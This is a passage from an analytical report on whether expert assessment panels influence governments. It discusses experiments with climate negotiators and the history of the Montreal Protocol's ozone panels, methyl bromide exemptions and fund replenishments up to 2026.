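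The interviewers first asked each person how likely it was that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries carried out their pledges. They then described a particular emissions path, showed what 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path. For comparison, the researchers repeated the main parts with European business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock negotiation. Their preprint gives the number of students as 140 in the main text and 113 in the methods section.

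About 19 percent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61 percent moved toward it, and 18 percent did not change their answers. The average distance between the policymakers' probabilities and the forecast fell from 0.41 to 0.32, so seeing the models' results closed only about a fifth of the gap. On this scale, 0 means that two sets of probabilities are identical, and about 1.4 means that two people are each certain of a different outcome. The students began with similar estimates but ended closer to the models, and 25 percent adopted the forecast almost exactly.

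Active negotiators ended further from the forecast than other policymakers at the conference. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate to give an answer that departs from their country's position, whatever they privately believe. Policymakers were also more confident in their first estimates than the students were. The size of the difference between negotiators and other policymakers depends on how the researchers handled the data. It is statistically significant on most measures, but on one of the broadest, whether a person moved closer to the forecast overall, it is significant only with the raw answers.

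Only 18 percent of policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100, so the researchers rescaled the rest. The students did no better. A panel that expects delegates to combine several probabilities in their heads is probably expecting too much.

It is debatable whether the policymakers were wrong to keep their own estimates. The preprint describes adopting the forecast as "the rational thing to do" for anyone without special knowledge of the models. The published version is more cautious and accepts that people who knew of controversies about the forecast could reasonably give more weight to their own views. Some policymakers may also have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given and based their answers on what they expected governments to do, which would be a sensible forecast but would answer a different question.

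Some evidence suggests that a panel's influence varies with a country's situation. On several measures, policymakers from countries vulnerable to climate change, emerging economies and the largest emitters ended further from the forecast than non-negotiators from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These policymakers may distrust models built mainly elsewhere, which would fit the argument that credibility depends on the audience. But the researchers did not test that explanation, and they could assign only 154 of the 217 people to a country or region.

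The design of the chart affected how closely policymakers' answers matched the forecast. Each person saw one of three charts, assigned at random. The plainest showed the average forecast and a box containing 90 percent of the models' results. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the most detailed chart gave answers closer to the forecast in every temperature range except warming of more than 4°C, the highest of the four. Policymakers rated the three charts as equally credible. The choice of chart made no significant difference to the students, so testing it on students alone would have missed the effect.

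### Probability words and messages about consensus

The climate panel also reports uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent and "very unlikely" no more than 10 percent. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, what probabilities such statements conveyed. Readers generally gave answers closer to 50 percent than the panel had intended, taking near-certain effects to be less certain and improbable ones to be more probable.

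Putting the numerical range next to the word in the sentence reduced the error and helped readers tell the terms apart. This held across the countries and languages. The participants were members of the public, but the result also matters for diplomats, many of whom read the reports in a second language. Misread words are unlikely to explain why the Paris policymakers moved so little, since their answer sheet already put the numbers beside the words.

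A panel may also influence governments indirectly, by showing voters that experts agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of telling some of its more than 10,000 participants that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by nearly half a standard deviation. Their own belief in climate change rose by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their support for public action did not directly increase. A panel that mainly announces agreement would probably have a similarly small effect on policy, at least where the public has already heard the message.

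### What these designs leave out

The threshold games are good evidence that a wide range of possible thresholds can destroy cooperation among people who would gain by cooperating. They are much weaker evidence about how often governments will fail to cooperate. The players were mostly students or online volunteers making decisions about small sums of money in a short session. They were equally rich and faced equal losses. In Magdeburg any disaster came within minutes, whereas governments often weigh a cost now against a harm decades later.

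Each player also decided alone and paid with their own money. A government that accepts a panel's finding still has to deal with companies that would lose if it acted, ministries that represent those companies, and an election. None of the experiments described here included lobbying. The Paris study did involve real negotiators, but it collected only their forecasts, so it cannot show whether those who moved furthest toward the models would also have agreed to larger cuts.

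The games also left out the hardest part of a panel's job, which is getting rival governments to accept its findings. The experimenter announced the range, and no player had a reason to suspect that a rival had helped to write it, so the results from groups that knew the threshold probably make real panels look more effective than they are. The failures under uncertainty, however, could exaggerate the difficulty of cooperating, since governments can write penalties into a treaty or pay each other to cooperate, and the students could do neither.

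Hurlstone and colleagues add that nobody can say which laboratory range matches the real uncertainty about the climate, or whether half of a player's tokens is comparable to what a country would have to spend. The figure of 15.8 chips therefore should not be converted into degrees or tonnes.

### How a panel might state its uncertainty

The Magdeburg results support the theory's prediction that locating a threshold increases cooperation more than refining estimates of the damage does. Those estimates can still matter for other decisions, such as how much to spend on protecting people from the harm.

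Because cooperation depends so much on the width of the range, a panel's experts may be tempted to understate it. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160, while most groups had at least a fair chance when it was 145 to 155, a difference of only five chips at each end. Experts who want governments to act could narrow a range by that much and justify the change as expert judgment. But a standing panel has to report again in a few years, and if its next range is wider, governments that disliked the first report will have a good reason to dismiss both.

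Sometimes a panel cannot honestly make the range narrow enough. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to be effective for triggering action or setting goals. Experimental results partly contradict this. Hurlstone and colleagues, reviewing earlier games, report that players contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none. The extra contributions are usually not enough to avoid the loss, so the panel should report the threshold but not expect fear of it to hold an agreement together.

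A panel in this position could tell governments how much risk remains at each level of cuts. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, it would report that 120 units of cuts leave an 80 percent chance of disaster and 180 leave a 20 percent chance. Governments could then choose a limit and attach a penalty for breaking it, as the ozone treaty does with its trade restrictions. A state tempted to break the limit would know exactly where it is, even though nobody knows where the natural threshold is.

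The studies of readers support printing the number beside every probability word and showing the individual estimates behind a range. Authors should also test drafts on serving delegates, because the chart that helped policymakers in Paris did not help students.

Timing deserves as much care as wording. In the online game with the shifted threshold, players' initial proposals and pledges did not predict their group's final contribution, but those they made halfway through the game did. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that governments should have to submit new commitments when they receive a sufficiently precise warning. A treaty could require this after each report from its panel, while there is still time for larger cuts to work.

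## Case history: the ozone treaty, 1974 to 1999

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol at five meetings between 1990 and 1999, each after reports from the treaty's panels. But they had agreed to the first limits, which halved their use of CFCs, in September 1987, and the standing panels first reported in the summer of 1989. The panels therefore cannot explain why there was a treaty, and any influence they had must show in the later changes to the limits.

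### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upward until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reactions unchanged, so it can destroy many more. The British scientist James Lovelock had already measured CFCs in the air and calculated that nearly all those ever released were still there.

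In 1975 Johnson Wax, an American maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other large American firms did the same (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The United States government did not ban most CFC aerosols until 1978. European governments rejected that approach, and American producers lost an estimated fifth of the world market as a result.

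Scientific reviews did little to settle the matter over the next few years, and may have slowed action. The US National Academy of Sciences first predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, and in 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the remaining uses. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules anyway, and the proposal stalled. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped funding research on substitutes.

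Reviews of the alternatives to CFCs were no more useful to people who wanted limits. Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone regime, describes two reviews from 1979 in his article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by no more than 25 percent, whatever the price, and an Academy committee put the limit at 50 percent. Advocates of deeper cuts could not rebut these figures because the people who knew the technology worked for the industry.

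In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or natural weather patterns had caused it.

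The next big review appeared in 1986. WMO, NASA and several other agencies had brought together about 150 scientists under Robert Watson, a NASA atmospheric scientist. They found that levels of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, had nearly doubled in the air in ten years. They calculated that if emissions continued at their 1980 rate, the world would lose about 9 percent of its ozone in the second half of the 21st century. They also identified other chemicals that could destroy ozone.

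Historians can trace at least one effect of the review. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, combined models and assumptions like those in the review with the latest production figures. These showed that growing demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the loss of spray cans. Growing production led to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont's managers accepted that production should not rise above its existing level, and in September 1986 first the industry's lobby group and then DuPont publicly supported international limits. Steed also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing, so the science was not the company's only reason.

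Formal negotiations began that December. The United States wanted a near-total phase-out, while the European Community, whose producers still sold CFCs for spray cans, would accept little more than a freeze. They settled on a freeze for halons and, for CFCs, a freeze followed by cuts that would reach 50 percent by 1999, though no scientific review had identified that level as safe.

### What halving emissions would have done

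The concentration of a CFC changes each year by the amount that emissions add, minus the amount that the atmosphere destroys:

yearly change = (tonnes emitted ÷ tonnes that make up one part per trillion) − (concentration ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime is roughly the average number of years a molecule survives. The lifetimes, 1985 emissions and conversion factors (23,200 tonnes per part per trillion for CFC-11 and 20,400 for CFC-12) come from *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter by Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues in the science panel's 1991 report. With rounded 1985 concentrations, the equation gives these results.

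| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in 1985 (parts per trillion) | 210 | 380 |
| Lifetime (years) | 55 | 116 |
| Emissions in 1985 (tonnes) | 360,000 | 450,000 |
| Added by a year's emissions (parts per trillion) | 15.5 | 22.1 |
| Destroyed in a year (parts per trillion) | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Net yearly rise at 1985 emissions | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| Net yearly rise after halving emissions | 3.9 | 7.8 |
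| Cut in emissions that stops the rise | 75% | 85% |

Halving emissions would have slowed the rise of CFC-11 and CFC-12 but not stopped it, because the atmosphere destroys so little of either gas each year. At that rate, CFC-12 would have kept rising for more than a century, toward about 1,280 parts per trillion, more than three times its 1985 concentration. Holding both gases steady required immediate cuts of about three-quarters in CFC-11 emissions and 85 percent in CFC-12 emissions.

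Governments knew before they signed how large a cut would stabilise the atmosphere, but they agreed to a smaller one. In 1986, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, EPA officials were already telling the public that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. A year later governments adopted a 50 percent cut spread over a decade.

The treaty was also weaker than a worldwide cut of 50 percent. Developing countries that used little could raise their consumption to 0.3 kilograms per person for ten years. The treaty did not cover methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, two chlorine-rich industrial chemicals. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), a summary of the first panel reports, projected that total chlorine would rise from 2.7 parts per billion in 1986 to about 8 by 2050 under the 1987 rules, even if every country took part.

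Experts could project chlorine much more confidently than ozone, because the chlorine calculation needs only emissions and lifetimes. For the same 8 parts per billion of chlorine, models predicted that high latitudes would lose a further 7 to 11 percent of their ozone, or 3.5 to 7 percent if they allowed for carbon dioxide cooling the upper air. None included the reactions that occur on ice crystals over the poles. Officials who argued from chlorine could avoid the dispute over the models, which is the kind of framing Litfin attributed to knowledge brokers.

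### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's reversal

Shortly after governments signed the Protocol, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole reported high levels of chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine from industrial chemicals was destroying the ozone there. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group that NASA had organised under Watson to re-examine the measurements, reported that the Northern Hemisphere was losing ozone too. The loss was 1.7 to 3 percent, and up to 6 percent in winter. Models had predicted that such losses were decades away. *Chemistry and the Environment* describes the panel's report as the first broadly based scientific consensus that ozone had declined over much of the globe by more than natural variation could explain.

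DuPont reacted within days. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Once the findings were public, McFarland, the only industry member of the Trends Panel, advised the company to curtail production. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFCs entirely.

Maxwell and Briscoe regard this as less of a turning point than it looks, since DuPont had been moving toward substitutes since 1986 and its managers knew that the findings would bring stricter rules. An official at ICI, its British competitor, also found the announcement unsurprising. But DuPont's chairman would hardly have defended continued production three weeks earlier if the company had already planned to announce a phase-out in March. The report probably changed the timing of the decision more than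 the decision itself.

In March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers, who had resisted deep cuts in 1987, agreed to end CFC production by the end of the century. That May, governments at the first Meeting of the Parties in Helsinki declared that they would phase out CFCs no later than 2000.

The Trends Panel was an ad hoc group that reported once. The parties approved the four standing panels at the same Helsinki meeting and received the panels' findings only that summer. So governments had reached political agreement on the most important decision in the treaty's history, to end CFC production instead of halving it, before any standing panel had reported.

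### What the first panel reports added

The 1989 science panel, which Watson co-chaired, involved 136 scientists from 25 countries. Large ozone losses over Antarctica had begun in the late 1970s, when the air held 1.5 to 2 parts per billion of chlorine, and by 1989 it held about 3. The panel concluded that the hole would close only when chlorine fell below that earlier level again, which gave governments a target. The panel had thus located the threshold in Barrett's model fairly precisely, though the world had already crossed it.

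UNEP projected how different rules would affect chlorine levels, assuming that all countries would take part and that demand for the goods and services then using CFCs would grow by 3 percent a year until 2050. For each phase-out, it also assumed that hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of substitutes that contain chlorine but break down much sooner, would replace some of the CFCs.

| Rules | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) | After 2050 | Antarctic ozone hole |
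|---|---|---|---|
| The 1987 Protocol | About 8 | About 10 by 2100 | As bad as in 1989, or worse |
| CFC phase-out by 2000 | About 6 | About 7 by 2100 | As bad as in 1989, or worse |
| CFC phase-out and a freeze on methyl chloroform | About 4.5 | Steady | Similar to 1989 |
| Phase-out of CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 | Steady | Unchanged |
| The same phase-outs, with fewer and weaker HCFCs as substitutes | Just under 3 | Below 2 some time after 2100 | Closes after 2100 |

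If governments had done only what they promised in Helsinki, chlorine in the air would still have doubled. Much of the remaining chlorine came from methyl chloroform, a cheap cleaning solvent. Industry released around 600,000 tonnes of it a year, more than of any single CFC. It looked like a minor problem because a tonne of it destroys only 10 to 16 percent as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11 and it lasts only about six years in the air. But at that rate of release, on the figures that Prather and colleagues used, methyl chloroform alone would keep about 0.5 parts per billion of chlorine in the air, a sixth of the 1985 total, and the experts expected its use to grow.

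The panels also estimated that each further year of CFC emissions at the 1989 rate would delay the return of atmospheric chlorine to 2 parts per billion by about five years. A year of emissions adds only around 0.1 parts per billion, but by the time the total nears 2, chlorine is leaving the air so slowly that it takes several years to lose what remains of that addition.

### Which uses already had substitutes

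The technology panel, with 110 experts from 22 countries, went through the uses of CFCs and halons one at a time. Its conclusions, as UNEP summarised them, were quite specific:

- Spray cans: substitutes existed for everything except some medical products and a few minor uses.
- Foams (25 percent of CFC consumption): makers could cut their use by 60 to 70 percent by 1993 and virtually end it by 1995, mostly by switching to HCFCs.
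- Solvents (16 percent): every use could end by 2000, through many different methods, including cleaning with water.
- Refrigeration and air conditioning (25 percent): many new designs could already do without CFCs, but replacing existing equipment would take 15 to 20 years.
- Halons: no chemical matched them, but restricting them to essential uses and managing existing stocks could halve consumption by 1997.

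Adding these up, the panel judged that the world could cut its use of the five CFCs in the treaty by 95 to 98 percent by 2000. That November a working group of governments rewrote the summary as UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which gives the figure as at least 95 percent and extends it to carbon tetrachloride. It also adds an estimate that methyl chloroform could feasibly be reduced by 90 to 95 percent.

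The economics panel of 1989 thought that the first 50 percent of a worldwide cut in CFCs would have little or no net cost, whereas RAND had estimated ten years earlier that the United States could cut at most 25 percent at any price. The cut that governments had bargained over so hard in 1987 was apparently almost free, although the panel could draw on two more years of technical progress than the negotiators.

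The new estimates were so much higher partly because different people made them, under different pressures. Companies that used CFCs had nothing to gain in 1979 by helping regulators find alternatives, but in 1989 they faced a binding cut and calls to deepen it. Users in the United States were especially exposed because they had already given up CFCs in spray cans, the easiest large use to replace. According to Parson's article in Issues in Science and Technology, the panel offered these companies help they needed by bringing together the best engineers from other firms to work on the same problem, with protection from antitrust law. Most participants came from companies that used CFCs. The organisers excluded CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators did not trust them.

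The organisers also mixed people with conflicting interests. An engineer whose firm sold one alternative sat with advocates of others and with users who would have to pay if the change came too fast. Since they all understood the technology, they could challenge each other's exaggerations. Parson adds that participants went home and persuaded their own industries to adopt what they had discussed, so the panel enlarged the range of feasible cuts as well as reporting on it. A panel that only measures the ozone layer cannot change what it reports on in this way.

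He also notes that the arrangement worked poorly where participants believed they could still block further controls. They did not take the work seriously, and their reports were weak and easy to challenge. By his account, the technology panel could not have done its work before 1987, because only the treaty gave companies a reason to help.

### Tightening the limits, 1990 to 1999

The parties used the first panel reports at their London meeting in June 1990. The table lists the five meetings, with the dates that applied to developed countries. The order of reports and decisions follows NOAA's published chronology.

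| Meeting | Latest full reports | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1989 | End CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005; create an interim fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1991 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996; limit HCFCs; freeze methyl bromide |
| Vienna, 1995 | 1994 | Set end dates for methyl bromide and for developing countries' use of CFCs; lower the cap on HCFCs |
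| Montreal, 1997 | 1994 | Bring forward the end of methyl bromide to 2005; require licences for trade in the listed chemicals |
| Beijing, 1999 | 1998 | Limit production of HCFCs; add bromochloromethane, a solvent |

For the meeting in Copenhagen, the science panel calculated when chlorine would return to its old level under a range of schedules. Prather and colleagues began with the rules agreed in London. They also assumed that countries would stop using HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, by 2040. The parties had so far adopted that date only as a non-binding aim. They then changed one thing at a time. The last column of the table shows how each change affected total exposure, which is the amount by which chlorine exceeds its 1985 level, added up over the years.

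| Schedule | Chlorine falls below 3 parts per billion | Below 2 | Change in total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| London rules | 2027 | 2061 | |
| A fifth of CFCs replaced by a long-lived HCFC | 2032 | 2063 | +18% |
| HCFC-22 ends by 2020 instead of 2040 | 2020 | 2058 | −8% |
| CFCs and carbon tetrachloride end three years earlier | 2017 | 2054 | −33% |
| Those two, methyl chloroform and HCFC-22 all end on the faster CFC schedule | 2009 | 2048 | −53% |
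| All emissions stop in 1993 | 2005 | 2042 | −64% |

A delegate could read the consequences of a proposal from such a table. For example, ending CFCs three years sooner would bring the recovery forward by seven years. The table also showed that even a complete halt in 1993 would have brought recovery forward by only 19 years, which left little to decide about the date. The proposals had more effect on total exposure, which matters more for skin cancer because the risk builds up with ultraviolet radiation over a lifetime.

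None of these schedules much changed the peak chlorine level, which would come in the late 1990s at about 4.1 parts per billion. Even the complete halt lowered it by only 0.2 parts per billion.

A decade of decisions changed the long-run projections far more. Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels*, judged that the London rules greatly slowed the projected growth of chlorine until about 2040 but could have let that growth resume later. Copenhagen was the first agreement that made it certain chlorine would peak, and after Vienna in 1995 chlorine could not start growing again as long as every country complied.

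### Did the panels' findings shape these decisions?

At Copenhagen, the parties chose the beginning of 1996 as the date for ending CFCs, and they may simply have copied the American date. President George Bush had already announced in 1992 that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995, after DuPont executives, citing new measurements over the Arctic, encouraged the EPA to speed up. The parties' date also fit the technology panel's finding that substitutes would allow a virtual phase-out between 1995 and 1997.

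Methyl chloroform is a better example of the panels' influence. Governments had promised in Helsinki to deal with other ozone-depleting chemicals as soon as feasible, without saying which. The panels showed how much this solvent would add to chlorine in the atmosphere and that industry could replace almost all of it. A year later, governments added it to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. The EPA had published similar projections in 1988, so governments might have acted on those alone. But the EPA's projections lacked the agreement of scientists from 25 countries and a list of substitutes from the engineers who used the solvent.

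The effect showed up in the atmosphere quickly. In 1998 the science panel reported that the combined amount of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere had peaked in about 1994. Chlorine from CFCs was still rising slightly, and the decline in total chlorine came mostly from methyl chloroform, which breaks down quickly enough that controlling it could bring early results.

Methyl bromide, a gas used to fumigate soil, is the strongest evidence that a panel raised an issue by itself. The ozone hole and the campaigns against spray cans had not drawn public attention to it. The science panel identified it as a significant ozone depleter in 1991, and experts produced a special report on it in 1992. That November, the parties agreed at Copenhagen to freeze its use in developed countries. American law also helped. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, required the EPA to phase out any chemical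 with an ozone-depleting potential of 0.2 or more, so once scientists put methyl bromide above that line, the United States had good reason to want other countries to accept limits as well. The panel lowered its estimate from 0.6 in 1994 to 0.4 in 1998, which was still well over the American threshold.

### Rival explanations

The dates contradict much of the conventional account of the ozone treaty, which Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* sets out as a sequence: scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments agreed on limits, and then industry invented substitutes. Johnson Wax gave up CFCs the year after the hypothesis appeared. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, though they were too toxic or too costly to sell. Governments signed the Protocol before anyone had established what caused the hole.

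Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gave the credit to a network of scientists and sympathetic officials. He argued that they gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced the timing and strictness of the rules. He thought their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the situation that other governments and firms faced.

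Much evidence supports this theory. Watson ran the 1986 review and the Trends Panel and then co-chaired the standing science panel, and McFarland brought the Trends Panel's findings directly into DuPont. But the network is defined so broadly that the theory is hard to test. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* charts the membership according to Haas, and includes Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, alongside Molina, Rowland and Watson. If the person who presented the American position belongs to the network, then the network shaped that position almost by definition. Several of the scientists had also been warning about CFCs for a decade before governments agreed on any limits, so the network's membership does not by itself explain why governments listened when they did.

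Parson (2003) explains the timing by arguing that authoritative assessments could change what governments and companies did in a way that research findings could not, however well known they were. He makes this argument in the chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, which covers the disputes over the period from 1986 to 1988, and elsewhere in his history. Most early assessments failed to have this effect because they were national, they disagreed with one another, and their estimates kept changing. The 1986 review was different because it was international and gave the opposing sides a single account of the evidence to argue from. After the treaty, he thinks, the technology panel mattered most, because each round of limits pushed companies to find substitutes and the panel's reports on those substitutes made the next round easier.

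The DuPont evaluation of 1986 and the chairman's letter of March 1988 both fit this account well. The aircraft results had been public for months when the letter was written, but DuPont moved only after the Trends Panel had assessed the whole body of evidence. But the panel's report also contained a new finding, that ozone was falling over populated countries, so it is difficult to say whether DuPont responded to the assessment or to the finding.

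American leadership explains some of the same events. The United States had already banned CFC aerosols, and a lawsuit had put the EPA on a timetable to decide on further domestic rules in 1987, so American producers preferred a treaty that would also bind their European competitors. This helps explain why negotiations progressed in 1986 and 1987. American leadership explains later events less well, since the strongest American negotiating effort produced only a 50 percent cut, and the European Community accepted a phase-out only after the new evidence of 1988.

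Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap commodities made by too many factories, and their real price had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so only government limits could create a market for the substitutes. On this account, DuPont's support for limits looks like good business.

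But DuPont had the same incentive in the early 1980s, when it abandoned its research on substitutes because it expected no regulation. By 1986 it did expect regulation, partly because of the scientific reviews. If industry interests explained the treaty, its terms should also have been friendlier to the substitutes. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and it lobbied hard to keep them. Congress limited them anyway in 1990, as did the treaty parties at Copenhagen two years later, after the panels had shown how much HCFCs could delay the ozone layer's recovery.

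The effect of public alarm is harder to judge. The image of a hole in the sky frightened people more than a slow decline in ozone could, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the resulting political pressure drove the negotiations in the absence of a scientific consensus. Benedick maintained that the negotiators left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Both can be right, since voters' alarm about the hole may have influenced ministers who never mentioned it in the negotiations. However, alarm was also high in 1975, when it led a few countries to ban spray cans but did not produce a treaty.

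Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting Approaches*, also complained of "revisionists" who called Montreal an easy victory with no lessons for climate policy. The low cost of substitutes did make agreement easier, but governments did not know before 1989 how low it was, and the 1979 studies had suggested it would be high.

Most of these explanations apply to the decision to limit CFCs and then to end their production. They explain less well why the parties extended the limits to other chemicals, and the case that the standing panels made a difference is strongest there. If governments would have phased out CFCs by 2000 without any panel, as the Helsinki declaration suggests, the 1989 projections put an upper bound on the benefit of the added controls. Chlorine in 2050 would have been about 6 parts per billion with the CFC phase-out alone and about 3.5 if methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride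 were also phased out. The panels do not deserve credit for all of that difference of 2.5 parts per billion, because the EPA was making the same case and some governments would probably have acted on it eventually. But one of these solvents was still growing by 3 percent a year, so a delay would have added substantially more chlorine to the atmosphere.

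## Ozone panel advice set against what governments decided

Since 2000 the panels have often given their advice as a figure, such as how many tonnes of a pesticide farmers need or how much money a fund should hold. Governments then settle on their own figure, which can be compared with the panels' figure. Advice about new limits or unexplained emissions is harder to compare with government decisions, but the dates still show whether the panels or governments acted first.

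### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Developed countries had to stop fumigating soil with methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. According to the Ozone Secretariat's primer, a use is critical if losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption" and growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. A government that thinks a use qualifies asks for a tonnage in January. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, which works under TEAP, recommends an amount around May and revises it after hearing the government's reply. The Meeting of the Parties decides at the end of the year.

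The largest dispute came before the exemptions began. In 2003 the treaty limited American consumption of methyl bromide to 30 percent of its 1991 level, and the United States asked for 39 percent in 2005, when use was supposed to end. Its strawberry and tomato growers said they had no equally good alternative. European governments objected to an exemption larger than the limit it replaced. The parties could not agree that November and had to hold the treaty's first extraordinary meeting, in Montreal in March 2004. They allowed the United States 35 percent but required it to take part of that from stocks, so that new supplies would not exceed 30 percent. Later that year they approved a further amount.

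TEAP's methyl bromide reports list what each country requested and received. These are the American figures for alternate years, in tonnes.

| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Approved as share of request | Approved as share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% | 37% |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 91% | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 86% | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 86% | 8% |
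| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 81% | 2% |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 100% | 1.5% |

The review cut the American request by at most a fifth in any one year, but over ten years the approved amount fell by 96 percent, and the request fell at nearly the same rate. Officials in Washington may have asked for less because they knew the committee would review every crop again the next year, or because growers were learning to use other fumigants. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

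The parties' decisions also had limited force inside the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing more new production than those decisions permitted when companies still held large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce.

By 2017 only five countries were still applying, for a total of 298 tonnes, and an Ozone Secretariat record of that year's presentations shows how the committee reached its figures. Argentina requested 120.7 tonnes for strawberries and tomatoes. The committee assumed that growers would cover the soil with films that hold the gas in, allowing a lower dose, and gave them three years to adopt the films. It subtracted another 10 percent for alternatives already on the market and capped the tomato figure at the previous year's exemption. It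 recommended 76.7 tonnes, more than a third less than Argentina had requested. It recommended the full amounts requested by Australia and Canada.

The committee did not subtract the stocks that a country already held. It also warned that continued supply under the exemptions was becoming a barrier to change, since growers who can still get the gas have little reason to try alternatives.

### What the fund needs and what donors pay

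The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of meeting the treaty's limits, and donor governments refill it every three years. Before each refill, TEAP estimates how much the fund needs. For 2012 to 2014, it estimated 390 to 477 million dollars, and the parties agreed on 450 million.

In 2026 the gap between TEAP's estimate and the sum governments agreed on was much wider. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) puts TEAP's first estimate for 2027 to 2029 at between 1.282 and 1.755 billion dollars. After governments questioned its method, TEAP lowered the range by about 4 percent, to between 1.230 and 1.692 billion, allAfrica (2026) reported from the November meeting in Kigali. The parties agreed on 695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat breaks down into 360 million of new contributions and 335 million carried over from earlier years. The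 total is 57 percent of the low end of TEAP's revised range, and the new money alone is 29 percent. For 2024 to 2026 the parties had agreed on a record 965 million, according to KT Press (2026).

Donors had already been arguing for a smaller sum. In 2025, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that the United States had repeatedly called the previous sum too high. At the July 2026 working group, where governments prepare the yearly meeting, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted TEAP to start from what countries actually consume instead of the most they are allowed to consume. TEAP answered that its terms of reference required it to calculate from the treaty's baselines. It had also assumed that the 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify it, which it conceded was optimistic. China, Indonesia and others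 replied that the fund should match the needs TEAP had identified.

The donors had a point, since the 335 million dollars left unspent equals more than a third of the record sum agreed three years earlier. TEAP's own task force also found in 2017 that, from 2005 to 2016, the fund's executive committee approved on average 16.8 percent less for an activity than its business plan set aside. But cutting TEAP's lowest figure for 2027 to 2029 by that proportion still leaves about 1.02 billion dollars, so past overestimates cannot account for most of the gap.

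Donors may also have been delaying costs. TEAP expects the fund to need another 1.1 to 1.3 billion dollars for 2030 to 2032, and it told delegates they could move some costs between periods. If its estimates are right, the money left out in Kigali will be needed just as developing countries reach their 2030 deadline for ending HCFCs. Both sides argued over TEAP's estimate, but the donors' budgets seem to have determined the final amount.

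### Faster limits in 2007 and 2016

Governments have made two large changes to the limits since 2000. Panel work came before both, but it did not settle the timing.

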